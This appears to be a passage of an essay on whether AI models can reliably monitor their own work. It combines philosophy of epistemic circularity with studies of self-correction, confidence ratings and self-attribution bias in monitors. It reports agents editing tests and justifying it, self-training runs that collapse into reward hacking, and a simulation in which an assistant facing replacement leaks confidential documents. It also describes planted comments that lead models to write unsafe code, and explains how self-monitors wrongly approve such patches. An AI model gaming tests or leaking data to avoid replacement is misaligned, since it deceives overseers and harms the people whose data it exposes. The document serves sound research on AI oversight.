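Philosophers have a more general version of the problem. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, compared using reason to show that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest, since an honest man and a liar would both say yes. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks what is wrong with such arguments, using the example of a track record for the senses. Someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and Alston looks out and sees that there is. After many such checks, he finds that 97% of the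 beliefs were true and concludes that the senses are reliable. But he has used his senses for every check. A camera would not avoid this, because somebody has to look at the photographs.

Alston calls this argument epistemically circular because the person making it has to rely on the conclusion in practice to accept the premises. It is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, since the conclusion is not among the premises. He defines a basic source of belief as one whose reliability nobody can support with a good argument except by using that source. He thinks the senses, memory and reasoning are probably all basic.

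Alston concludes that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. If the senses are in fact reliable, and a person may trust them without first showing this, then the premises are justified and so is the inference from them. But the argument can't rationally persuade someone who truly doubts the senses, because that person won't accept the premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites Alston's later remark that the same could be said for crystal balls. If crystal-gazing is reliable, its own record can show that it is, but this doesn't help anyone choose which sources to trust.

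A developer deciding whether to deploy a self-monitor needs to tell a good monitor from a bad one. Even on Alston's lenient view, the model's favourable review of its own reviews doesn't help the developer do this. But the developer is better placed than Alston's perceiver, because a language model is not a basic source for people, who can also run the code, read the files or ask an expert. They lose part of that advantage if the work becomes too difficult for people to judge without the model's help.

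### Bootstrapping

Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne shows how a perfect record can be worthless as evidence that a gauge is reliable. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, so she records the reading as correct. After many days she has a flawless record and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping.

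Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge happens to be reliable, and so are Roxanne's eyesight and her reasoning from many cases to a general conclusion. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she has learned that the gauge works without ever checking the tank. Nobody in the story doubts the gauge, so her procedure must have some flaw besides failing to persuade a doubter.

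Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, discusses the example under the heading of "no-lose" epistemology. Roxanne's test can't go badly for the gauge, and probability theory shows why that matters. Evidence changes the odds that the gauge is reliable by the ratio

P(record | reliable) / P(record | unreliable).

Roxanne would get a flawless record whether or not the gauge is reliable, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds that it is reliable don't change. If she checked it with a dipstick instead, a bad gauge would probably produce some mismatches, so a flawless record would be evidence that the gauge is reliable.

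The philosopher Stewart Cohen applies the same reasoning to colour vision. A person looks at a card that seems red, concludes that it is red, and counts this as a success. Cohen allows that the exercise could provide a little evidence, because faulty vision might make colours seem to change from moment to moment. But if red things always looked green, the person would notice nothing wrong. A consistency test can therefore catch random faults while missing systematic ones.

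*Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that a complete ban on bootstrapping would be unwarranted and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the case against reliabilism. Cohen considers a stricter principle, that a source can provide knowledge only if the person knows that the source is reliable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if that knowledge has to come first, a person needs another source to establish that the first is reliable, and the chain either goes on forever or returns to a source already in use. A developer who insisted on a verified monitor for every monitor would have the same problem. In practice, the chain can stop at something whose faults are unlikely to match the model's, such as a program that compares two files.

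### The independence principle

People sometimes have to judge their own reasoning. For example, a hospital doctor who has been awake for 27 hours may have to decide whether to trust a dose they have just calculated. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, argues that the doctor can't dismiss the worry about fatigue by pointing out that the patient's chart supports the dose, because fatigue may have impaired the doctor's reading of the chart. This holds even if the dose is correct.

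Christensen's independence principle says that people should assess how reliable their thinking about a question is without relying on that thinking. He had earlier stated a version for disagreements in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. If two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45, neither may use their own answer as evidence that the other made a mistake, and both should become much less confident in their answers.

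The friend's answer is a check because the friend might have reached a different answer from the same figures. Christensen points out that a person's own answer can't check their work in this way. Someone who works out $43 and then reflects that they got $43 has learned nothing more about the bill, whereas hearing $43 from the friend should make them more confident. An agent's statement that it is satisfied with its patch is more like that reflection than the friend's answer.

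Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving object that it is sometimes reasonable to use the disputed reasoning to dismiss a disagreement. Suppose a student first picks C on a multiple-choice question, then notices that C counts the same number twice and switches to A. If a friend answers C, it seems reasonable for the student to think that the friend fell for the trick. Christensen replies that the student can reach the same conclusion from a fact about the reasoning, without assuming it is correct: people who seem to have noticed a trick are usually right when they disagree with people who haven't.

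He tests this reply by changing the example. Now the exam also contains correct answers designed to look like tricks, and the friend has been right in half of their past disagreements of this kind. The student's reasoning about C is the same as before, but it no longer seems reasonable to dismiss the friend. This suggests that the student's record justified dismissing the friend in the original example.

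An agent may write that editing a test looked like cheating at first but is fine because the test is out of date. A monitor that finds this argument convincing has relied on the reasoning under review. It can instead use a fact about that reasoning, such as how often agents that give this excuse turn out to have broken the rule. People would have to supply that figure from cases they had judged themselves.

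Thomas Kelly raises a different objection, that the principle makes people disregard good evidence. If one person has read the evidence correctly and another has misread it, and both must ignore their own reasoning and meet halfway, the person who was right seems to lose out for no good reason. Christensen answers that his principle covers only how each should respond to the disagreement. On his view, the original evidence still bears on what each should believe, so the person who misread it has a further reason to change their mind. The problem remains in practice for a monitor, because an agent that gives way to a mistaken reviewer will sometimes abandon good work.

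It is also unclear how independent a second attempt has to be. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular episode of reasoning or a type of reasoning. A fresh copy of a model produces a new episode, so its reasoning is independent in the first sense, but it may not be in the second if the copy works through the same steps with the same weights. Christensen does think rechecking a sum can reasonably raise a person's confidence, because getting the same result twice makes a slip less likely.

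### Where circularity affects a self-checking model

One source of circularity is a model grading its rulings by the same standard it used to make them. Suppose a model sees nothing wrong with changing "outdated" tests, rules on 100 edits, and then marks its own rulings. A score of 100 out of 100 doesn't show that the rulings are right, just as Roxanne can't show that her gas gauge is accurate by checking it against beliefs she got from reading it. Cases that people have judged can break the circle, but only for the kinds of edit they include.

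The evidence can be circular even if the standard is sound. A reviewer that approves a patch based only on the agent's summary makes the same mistake as Roxanne, who recorded the gauge's reading as the level in the tank. Using a different model as the reviewer wouldn't help, because it would read the same summary. The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the summary, which it can get by running the original tests itself and listing the files that have changed.

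A good way to detect both circularity and a lack of independence is to ask whether the check could have reported a failure. For example, a developer can give the reviewer failing code with a summary that describes it as working. If the reviewer still approves, its past approvals were weak evidence that the code worked.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

Circularity is more harmful when a model's verdicts on its own answers are used to train it. Developers often lack correct answers to hard questions, so some have tried rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. They have the model answer each question several times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reinforce the answers that match it.

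Training a model to always give its majority answer can raise its average accuracy while making it worse on some questions. For example, a model might answer 100 yes-or-no questions, giving the right answer 70% of the time on 70 of them and 45% of the time on the other 30. Its average accuracy is 62.5%. If training pushes it to give its majority answer every time, it will get all of the 70 right and all of the 30 wrong, raising its accuracy to 70%.

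Before training, the model agreed with itself less on the questions it usually got wrong, 55% of the time compared with 70% on the others, so disagreement could have triggered a closer look. After training, it makes fewer errors, but it agrees with itself on every question, including the 30 it gets wrong, which makes it useless for detecting the errors that remain.

Experiments have found both gains and failures. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems using majority votes as the reward, without giving them any correct answers. The trained models scored higher than the original models could by majority vote. The simple example doesn't allow for that because it treats each question separately, whereas learning from one problem presumably helped with others.

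Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of training for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At first the models reasoned better and their majority votes became more accurate, which improved the next round of training. But with prolonged training, they learned to maximise the reward without being correct, and their performance suddenly collapsed. The reward allows this because a model that gave the same answer to every question would agree with itself perfectly. A developer who tracked only self-agreement would have thought the run was successful, but testing the model on a small set of questions with known answers, kept out of training, would have revealed the collapse.

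The early gains show that circular training can sometimes help. A model's majority answer often contains information that a single answer lacks, and training can use it. But the link between agreement and accuracy can weaken as training goes on, and measuring self-agreement can't reveal when that has happened.

### What a self-check can still add

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 works is easy. The check also uses a different method from the search, so the same mistake is unlikely to affect both. For the same reasons, a model that struggles to write a program may be able to test it reliably. This advantage is smaller for rule violations, because deciding whether an edit counts as cheating takes much the same judgement before the edit as after it.

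A later check can also use information that the agent didn't have when it acted. An agent that misdiagnoses a bug may see a new error message when it runs the program, and can then reject its diagnosis. The post-decisional model describes this kind of error detection. Yeung and Summerfield quote the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt, who compared decisions to votes in a committee, where a choice made on the early votes may look mistaken once the rest come in. In Rabbitt's experiments, people detected fewer of their own errors when they had seen the stimulus only briefly. An agent that reviews its patch without running anything gets no new evidence, although it may still notice something that it overlooked.

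Even a monitor that shares half its errors with the agent provides some information. In the earlier example, it reduced the errors that slipped through from 10% of actions to 6%. If it also flags 5% of good actions by mistake, an alarm raises the probability that an action is an error from 10% to 47%. An approval lowers that probability only to 6.6%, compared with 2.3% for an independent monitor. A developer therefore has good reason to investigate this monitor's alarms, but should take only a little reassurance from its approvals.

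## Experiments on whether models notice errors as they reason

Early experiments on whether language models can correct their own errors were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2024) had models review their own answers without outside feedback and found that the models often changed right answers to wrong ones. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that self-correction works mainly when a model gets reliable outside feedback. They saw error detection as the main bottleneck.

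Tyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can find an error separately from whether they can fix it. Their benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, gives a model a worked solution and asks for the first wrong step. Models did badly at this, but they could correct a solution once they were told where the error was. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, find it unsurprising that models can make the correction, because continuing from the last correct step takes the same abilities as solving the problem.

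Models have since become much better at finding errors, especially reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran newer models on the same benchmark. These are some of their results, as the percentage of first errors that each model located:

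| Model | Matching brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking objects | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17 | 41 | 44 | 62 | 35 |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 15 | 57 | 76 | 83 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 38 | 77 | 76 | 84 | 51 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 89 | 83 | 91 | 92 | 64 |

The two Qwen3 models are the same size. The reasoning version did much better on three tasks and about the same on arithmetic and object tracking, so reasoning training explains only part of the progress since GPT-4.

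All these models only had to check a solution that the benchmark supplied. Monitoring itself while it works is harder for a model, because it has to notice an error that it has just made and treated as correct.

### Confidence at the first error

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested whether models notice errors in their reasoning as they make them. Four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the 14.7-billion-parameter Phi-4) solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they gave one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was correct (which Theron calls the on-track rating). If a model notices an error as it makes it, both ratings should fall at that step.

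The models made 15,200 attempts, eight per problem. Theron kept only problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so that a failure was probably an avoidable mistake and not a sign that the problem was too hard for the model. That left 3,873 attempts, of which 2,017 contained an error.

Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the errors. It received the problem, a reference solution and the model's steps with the ratings removed, and it named the earliest wrong step. Valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result did not count as a new error. On 200 solutions that people had marked, Opus found the exact step in 85 of the 100 flawed ones and found no error in 97 of the 100 correct ones. Theron checked 30 attempts by hand without seeing Opus's verdicts and agreed with it on 28. If Opus placed an error one step too early or too late, a fall in confidence could be missed, but ratings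 were just as high for the steps just before and after the one it named.

At the first error, the average on-track rating was 95.1% for Qwen, 97.2% for Llama, 99.2% for Mistral and 99.9% for Phi-4. Ratings fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors, 1.6% of Qwen's, fewer than 1% of Mistral's and none of Phi-4's. Llama's ratings also fell that much at 4.1% of comparable sound steps, so a drop was only weak evidence of an error.

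The models' on-track ratings also failed to reflect how the risk of error accumulates across steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the steps before it are, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The rating should therefore fall as a solution gets longer, but it nearly matched the confidence in the latest step.

### Why the matched controls matter

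A raw change in confidence is hard to interpret, because ratings can also change with the length of the solution or the difficulty of the problem. Theron therefore paired each error, where possible, with a sound step at the same depth in another attempt at the same problem. Relative to these sound steps, errors lowered Qwen's on-track rating by 0.36 points and Llama's by 1.23 points, and neither difference is large enough to use as an alarm. Without the comparison, Qwen would have seemed more confident when it made errors, because its rating rose by an average of 0.47 points at errors and 0.83 points at the matched sound steps.

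A step's position in the solution also distorts the AUROC. Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track, so most off-track steps come late in the solutions. Simply rating later steps as more likely to be off track would score between 0.69 and 0.74, while the models' on-track ratings scored between 0.50 and 0.60. When Theron compared only steps with the same number, the models' ratings scored between 0.500 and 0.561, little or no better than guessing.

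Among the explanations Theron considers, a model may become committed to a step by having just written it, which would fit Khullar and colleagues' finding that models judged their own patches better in a fresh conversation. The models may also be unable to judge the steps under any conditions. Theron could have distinguished between these two explanations by showing each model its own steps again in a fresh conversation, but left that for later work. Phi-4 is about twice the size of the other models and better at mathematics, yet its ratings were the least informative. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because Phi-4 comes from a different developer and contributed only 66 errors on 25 problems.

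A stated percentage may be a poor measure of whether a model notices its errors. A model can register an error internally and still write "95%", and *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a probe could separate right from wrong reasoning where stated confidence could not. Theron's result therefore applies only to confidence written as a percentage, and it comes only from mathematics. The four models all date from 2024, and none was trained as a reasoning model. The experiment gives a good reason not to let similar models prune their own work by stated confidence, but it provides little evidence about what current frontier models notice.

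### What happens when someone else supplies the doubt

Theron then tested whether the models could use a warning if they had one. Theron cut off each solution just after the first error, replaced both ratings there with 10% in one version and 95% in another, and had the same model continue. The 95% version controls for the effect of inserting text, because it differs from the 10% version only in the number.

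Doubt helped all four models recover from errors. Theron also inserted it after sound steps at the same depths, where it did harm. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer, with the 95% rating first and the 10% rating second:

| Model | After an error | After a sound step | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21.2 → 27.5 | 92.6 → 89.1 | 36% |
| Llama | 10.6 → 20.8 | 81.8 → 68.8 | 56% |
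| Mistral | 4.7 → 8.4 | 69.7 → 62.1 | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 → 24.5 | 93.8 → 75.7 | 45% |

The last column is the minimum share of alarms that must be right for the alarms to improve accuracy overall. If doubt raises accuracy by *g* points after an error and lowers it by *l* points after a sound step, a monitor with precision π changes accuracy by π*g* − (1 − π)*l* points per alarm on average. This is positive only if π is above *l* / (*g* + *l*). If the experiment had tested doubt only after errors, more doubt would have seemed always better.

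A second version instructed models to re-examine their work whenever the on-track rating fell below 50%. This made the effects larger for some models. Phi-4's gain after errors rose to 35 points, while Llama gained 15.9 points after errors and lost 22.8 after sound steps. With these instructions, the break-even precision ranged from about 20% for Phi-4 to 81% for Mistral. A monitor whose alarms are right 14% of the time, like the one in the earlier worked example, would make all four models less accurate under either set of instructions.

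When instructed to re-examine, Llama used words such as "wait" or "recalculate" in 92.3% of continuations after errors and 91.7% after sound steps. For Phi-4, both figures were 83.5%. The models were following the rating, and whether a step contained an error made almost no difference to how often they went back.

Theron concludes that the bottleneck is detecting errors, not repairing them. The evidence for poor detection is strong, but the models weren't good at repair either. When Theron inserted a sentence identifying the step with an error, no model reached the right answer in more than 43% of continuations, and Mistral did so in only 13% to 14%.

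### Finding the faulty step afterwards

Samanta and colleagues got better results by changing how models write their reasoning. Their system prompts a model for one complete thought at a time, so the solution is divided into numbered steps. If the answer is wrong, the model names the first bad step. The system then deletes everything from that step onwards, and the model continues from the remaining steps. For comparison, models also wrote an ordinary chain of thought and quoted the passage where they thought it went wrong.

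Across eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and questions on mathematics, science and common sense, the reasoning before the passage a model picked was error-free 60–80% of the time with numbered steps. With an ordinary chain of thought, it was error-free 30–45% of the time, because models tended to pick a passage after the original mistake. Models were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer when they continued from error-free reasoning.

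A model that always picked the first step as the error would get a perfect score on this measure, because deleting the whole solution removes every error. The larger models weren't doing this, since their choices clustered around the step that the reference gave. But the reference is uncertain, because the three frontier models that produced it all picked the same step in only 51% of cases.

In this test, the model had already been given the result of an outside check showing that its answer was wrong, so it only had to find the error. Theron's models also wrote in numbered steps, but they were not told that anything was wrong, and their confidence barely changed. The two results are compatible if clear steps help a model search for an error but don't prompt it to start looking.

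Samanta and colleagues then removed the outside check and let models decide for themselves whether an answer needed correcting. On average, the self-check flagged 68% of wrong answers but also 33% of right ones. The process turned 10.9% of initially right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of initially wrong ones. Taking nine verdicts on each answer did not solve the problem. When one vote against an answer was enough to flag it, the self-check caught 95% of wrong answers but also flagged 69% of right ones. When all nine had to agree, it flagged only 5% of right answers but missed 65% of wrong ones. In every version, the share of right answers that became wrong was larger than the share of wrong answers that were corrected.

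When a model flagged its answer as wrong but then couldn't find a faulty step, or kept revising until it reached the limit on attempts, Samanta and colleagues took this as a sign of a false alarm and went back to the first answer. With this rule, the system corrected more answers than it made wrong.

### Knowing which answers to trust

Models look more capable when they judge whole answers. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions and tasks covering areas such as learning, attention and social reasoning. After most answers, the model had to choose whether to keep or withdraw the answer. The main measure is the difference

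P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right),

which is zero for a model whose withdrawals have nothing to do with its errors.

Eight of the 20 models had an average difference of at least 15 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at 39. Five others, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly every answer, whether right or wrong. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers, even though almost all of them were right. A model's accuracy did not reliably indicate how well it chose which answers to withdraw. GLM-5 had the highest accuracy after Cacioli excluded R1 but ranked ninth at choosing which answers to withdraw, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth in accuracy and second at choosing.

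Cacioli based the test on Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring and control, and a difference of zero could result from a failure of either. The scores also varied greatly by task. Sonnet's difference was 8 points on the learning task and 93 on the magnitude-comparison task. Cacioli ran the test only once on each model, so some of this variation may be noise.

Six items in the learning task, which had wrong answers designed to look right, illustrate the shared errors from the earlier calculation. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer, and bet each time that they were correct. Whatever made a wrong answer attractive at first evidently made it just as attractive on review.

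Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models for a confidence score before they attempted a problem and another after they had answered. Accuracy generally rose with both scores. The score after answering had an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-OSS, 0.75 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.66 for Gemma 4. Yet the models didn't consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low. The title's claim that models don't act on their confidence fits the Claude models less well, because they tended to write less when their confidence was high, while several open models wrote more.

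Cao and colleagues built a controller to act on the scores instead. A small classifier, fitted separately to each model, takes both scores as input and decides whether to accept the answer or have the model try again. For each new attempt, the model receives the earlier answers and the stated reasons for doubt, but not the earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a fresh agent picks one. With Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions, this raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question.

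Much of that gain probably comes from having more attempts to choose from. Always making four attempts and having a model decide on an answer reached 53.7% without any confidence scores, though at nearly twice the cost. To isolate the effect of the scores, Cao and colleagues also retried at random on 100 questions, with the same average number of attempts. The controller got 47.0% right and random retries 45.7%, a gap too small to mean much with so few questions. The evidence for the scores is stronger on efficiency, because they help identify where another attempt is likely to improve the answer. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on the questions where Sonnet was least confident, and fell from 67% to 64% where it was most confident.

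Sonnet's confidence scores did not help to choose between attempts at the same problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, they typically varied by only about 0.05 between attempts, compared with 0.27 across problems. Sonnet seems to have judged mainly how hard the problem was, and much less whether a particular solution had gone wrong.

This could explain much of the apparent conflict with Theron, since a model can get a good AUROC on a mix of easy and hard problems just by recognising the hard ones. Theron left out problems that a model almost always or almost never solved, then looked for a change at one particular step, which removes most of the advantage of recognising difficulty. The studies also used different models, so training may account for some of the gap. An agent could use this kind of confidence to decide whether to ask for help before starting a difficult task, but not to find which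 line of a patch is wrong.

### Backtracking without a prompt

Reasoning models often write "wait" and go back over a step without being asked to. The model may have detected an error, or it may be checking out of habit, since it can learn from training that successful solutions contain a lot of checking. If backtracking reflects error detection, it should follow errors more often than correct steps and tend to improve the answer.

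The reflection that models write after reaching an answer seems to be largely routine and rarely corrects errors. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and identified every point where a model reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections made up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would be more useful.

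Some of this was unavoidable, because a correct first answer leaves nothing to correct. Kang and colleagues also counted only what came after the first answer, so they would miss a model that caught its mistake before then. Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two ordinary models on solutions containing different amounts of reflection. More reflection in the training data made the models better at solving problems but barely better at correcting themselves. Their first answers became 3.75 points more accurate on average, while the accuracy they gained from later reflection rose by only 0.3 points.

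When a model backtracks is more informative than whether it does. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) analysed 6,000 attempts by the reasoning model Qwen3-8B at 60 competition problems. Most successful attempts contained at least one moderately serious reversal. On the 2024 problems, the first one typically came after about 2,500 words in successful attempts and 3,500 in failed ones. Failed attempts had more than three times as many clusters of reversals, and were still reversing near the end. A single early reversal is therefore not a concern, but a late cluster suggests that the model is stuck. A separate monitor could use that pattern even if the model doesn't.

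In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used a stricter criterion, counting only attempts in which a model shifted to a different approach partway through. They examined more than a million attempts, mostly by small models they had trained to reason, and found such shifts in about 6%. The smallest model succeeded in 2.6% of attempts with a shift and 16.4% of those without one. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because more than 80% of the shifts came from sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14% and 33%. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8.

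A model may change course because its attempt is already failing, so the remaining gap doesn't prove that changing course does harm. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also had the model answer again with an added instruction to reconsider, whatever its first answer had been. In mathematics this raised accuracy by 8.4 points, turning about 50,600 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. The instruction did not depend on the model noticing anything, so the gain is evidence that reconsidering can help, but it doesn't show whether models know when to do it.

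Inserted errors give better evidence of detection. Von Recum and colleagues took correct reasoning from nine reasoning models, added a false step or an invented mathematical fact, and let each model continue. The models nearly always recovered. Their expressions of doubt rose sharply after the insertion, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt also rose, though less, when the added step was correct. In one case, the model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct". The models may therefore have been reacting partly to text they wouldn't have written themselves. All nine models could also already solve every problem in the test, which makes a false step easier to recognise.

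Models recover much less often from their own mistakes than from mistakes inserted into their reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models. On school-level word problems, three models based on DeepSeek R1 gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases even though their written reasoning had reached a wrong one. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Without any inserted error, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its chains of thought on the same kind of problem, and its final answer was correct in only about one in nine of those cases.

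This difference resembles what other researchers call the self-correction blind spot, but problem difficulty could also explain it. The inserted errors were mostly in problems the models could solve, while the models' own errors were mostly in problems they found hard. A cleaner test would compare how often a reasoning model backtracks after its own errors and after sound steps at the same point in the same problem, as Theron did with confidence ratings.

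*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) provides the best evidence that unprompted backtracking can be selective. It studies a model that doesn't write its reasoning down, tracking which multiple-choice answer the model favours at each internal step. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for several steps and then switched permanently to another. Accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. Habitual rechecking wouldn't single out the most tempting wrong answer. The model was still better at rejecting a bad answer than at finding the right one, since it switched to the correct answer only 52% of the time.

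## Experiments comparing self-checks with checks by others

It is hard to compare how well a model detects its own errors and inserted ones when the two come from problems of different difficulty. A cleaner design keeps the work the same and changes only whether it is presented as the model's own.

### Rating the same action twice

Khullar and colleagues ran this experiment on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A model wrote a patch, then rated it out of 10 twice, once as a proposal in a new conversation and once as its own earlier reply. The patch was identical both times, so apart from random variation, any difference in the ratings came from the setting. The researchers use the term "self-attribution bias" for a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In a third format, the model wrote and rated the patch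 in a single reply.

The AUROCs given earlier for bug-fixing patches (0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn) come from this experiment. They seem to be for a single monitor, but all ten models showed the bias in at least some tests.

In another coding test, this one on security, the researchers hid comments in a project's files, supposedly from its maintainers, that told the model to write unsafe code. They kept only the patches in which it had obeyed, then asked the model whether the project should accept them. In one setting, self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch.

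The computer-use tests involved tasks such as sorting email and responding to system notifications. In one simulation, an assistant threatened with replacement could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw the leak in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in which it rated its own action as riskier were five to ten times less common.

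Telling a model who wrote the patch made little difference. In a new conversation, a model's average rating typically moved by less than half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Deleting "you wrote this" from the prompt therefore does little if the patch stays in the conversation. More reasoning didn't consistently help either, although Khullar and colleagues report varying the amount only for Claude Sonnet 4 on the unsafe patches.

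In the bug-fixing test, the bias appeared only when the model had written the patch and the patch was placed where the model's own reply would be. Putting a patch from another source in that position did not make the ratings less accurate. The model rated its own patch accurately in a new conversation, so recognizing its own style can't fully explain the bias. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an answer acts as a commitment, but they haven't identified the mechanism.

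The pattern is less consistent outside coding. In computer-use scenarios supplied by the researchers, models were more lenient towards risky actions when these were presented as the models' own. But when essays they hadn't written were presented as theirs, seven of the ten models judged them more harshly on average. The tasks were short, so it is unclear how large the bias would be after hours of work on a real project.

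### Why borrowed examples overstate a self-monitor's quality

Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples because agents don't reliably produce serious violations when needed. Suppose failing patches in the set are rated about 3 out of 10 and working ones about 8, so the developer blocks anything rated below 5. In use, the agent rates its own failing patches 6, so none are blocked. These numbers are invented, but Khullar and colleagues found this pattern, and ratings rose more for a model's own failing patches than for its working ones.

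Raising the threshold won't fully repair the monitor, because a higher threshold fully corrects only for an equal rise in every rating. When the ratings of bad patches rise more than those of good ones, the two groups overlap, and every threshold either lets more bad patches through or blocks more good ones. The developer has to test the monitor on actions the agent has just taken, in the format the deployed system will use, to find out how much accuracy it has lost.

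### The self-correction blind spot

A model that rates its work on request may still not correct an error unprompted. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then letting the model continue. The simplest errors were claims such as 1 + 1 = 3. The others were faulty solutions to school-level word problems and real mistakes that an earlier model had made in harder mathematics. The self-correction blind spot is

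1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message).

It is 0 for a model that corrects both equally well and 1 for a model that corrects only the user. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, it averaged 64.5%. The table gives the average share of cases in which these models reached the right answer:

| Where the error appeared | Simple tasks | Word problems | Harder mathematics |
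|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| Model's reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

Adding the word "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. Some models had written nothing more after the error. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but its own reply looks finished once it contains an answer, so part of the blind spot may come from stopping there rather than from failing to recognise the error.

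Tsui traces the problem to training data. In ordinary instruction data, only 5–10% of examples have a sentence that starts with a word such as "wait" or "however". Two large datasets written by reasoning models have medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B got 5% right, which rose to 79% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning turned on, it got 89% right.

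However, reasoning training may teach a model to resume checking without teaching it to judge its own work fairly. Tsui planted the errors, so none of the tested models had produced them, and Khullar and colleagues still found self-attribution bias in reasoning models judging what they had just written.

Self-preference is a different bias, in which a model choosing between several answers favours its own. Khullar and colleagues describe earlier research that found GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and linked this ability to self-preference. Other researchers traced the preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. Self-preference can be harmless, since a strong model's own answer may be the best one. Starting a new conversation removes the cue behind self-attribution bias, but the text's wording remains familiar to the model. If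 familiarity is the problem, the developer needs a different model to do the checking.

### Programs written separately

Engineers faced the same question about independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority output. If the programs fail independently, three programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs would produce a wrong majority only about three times in a million runs.

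In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran all of them on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases.

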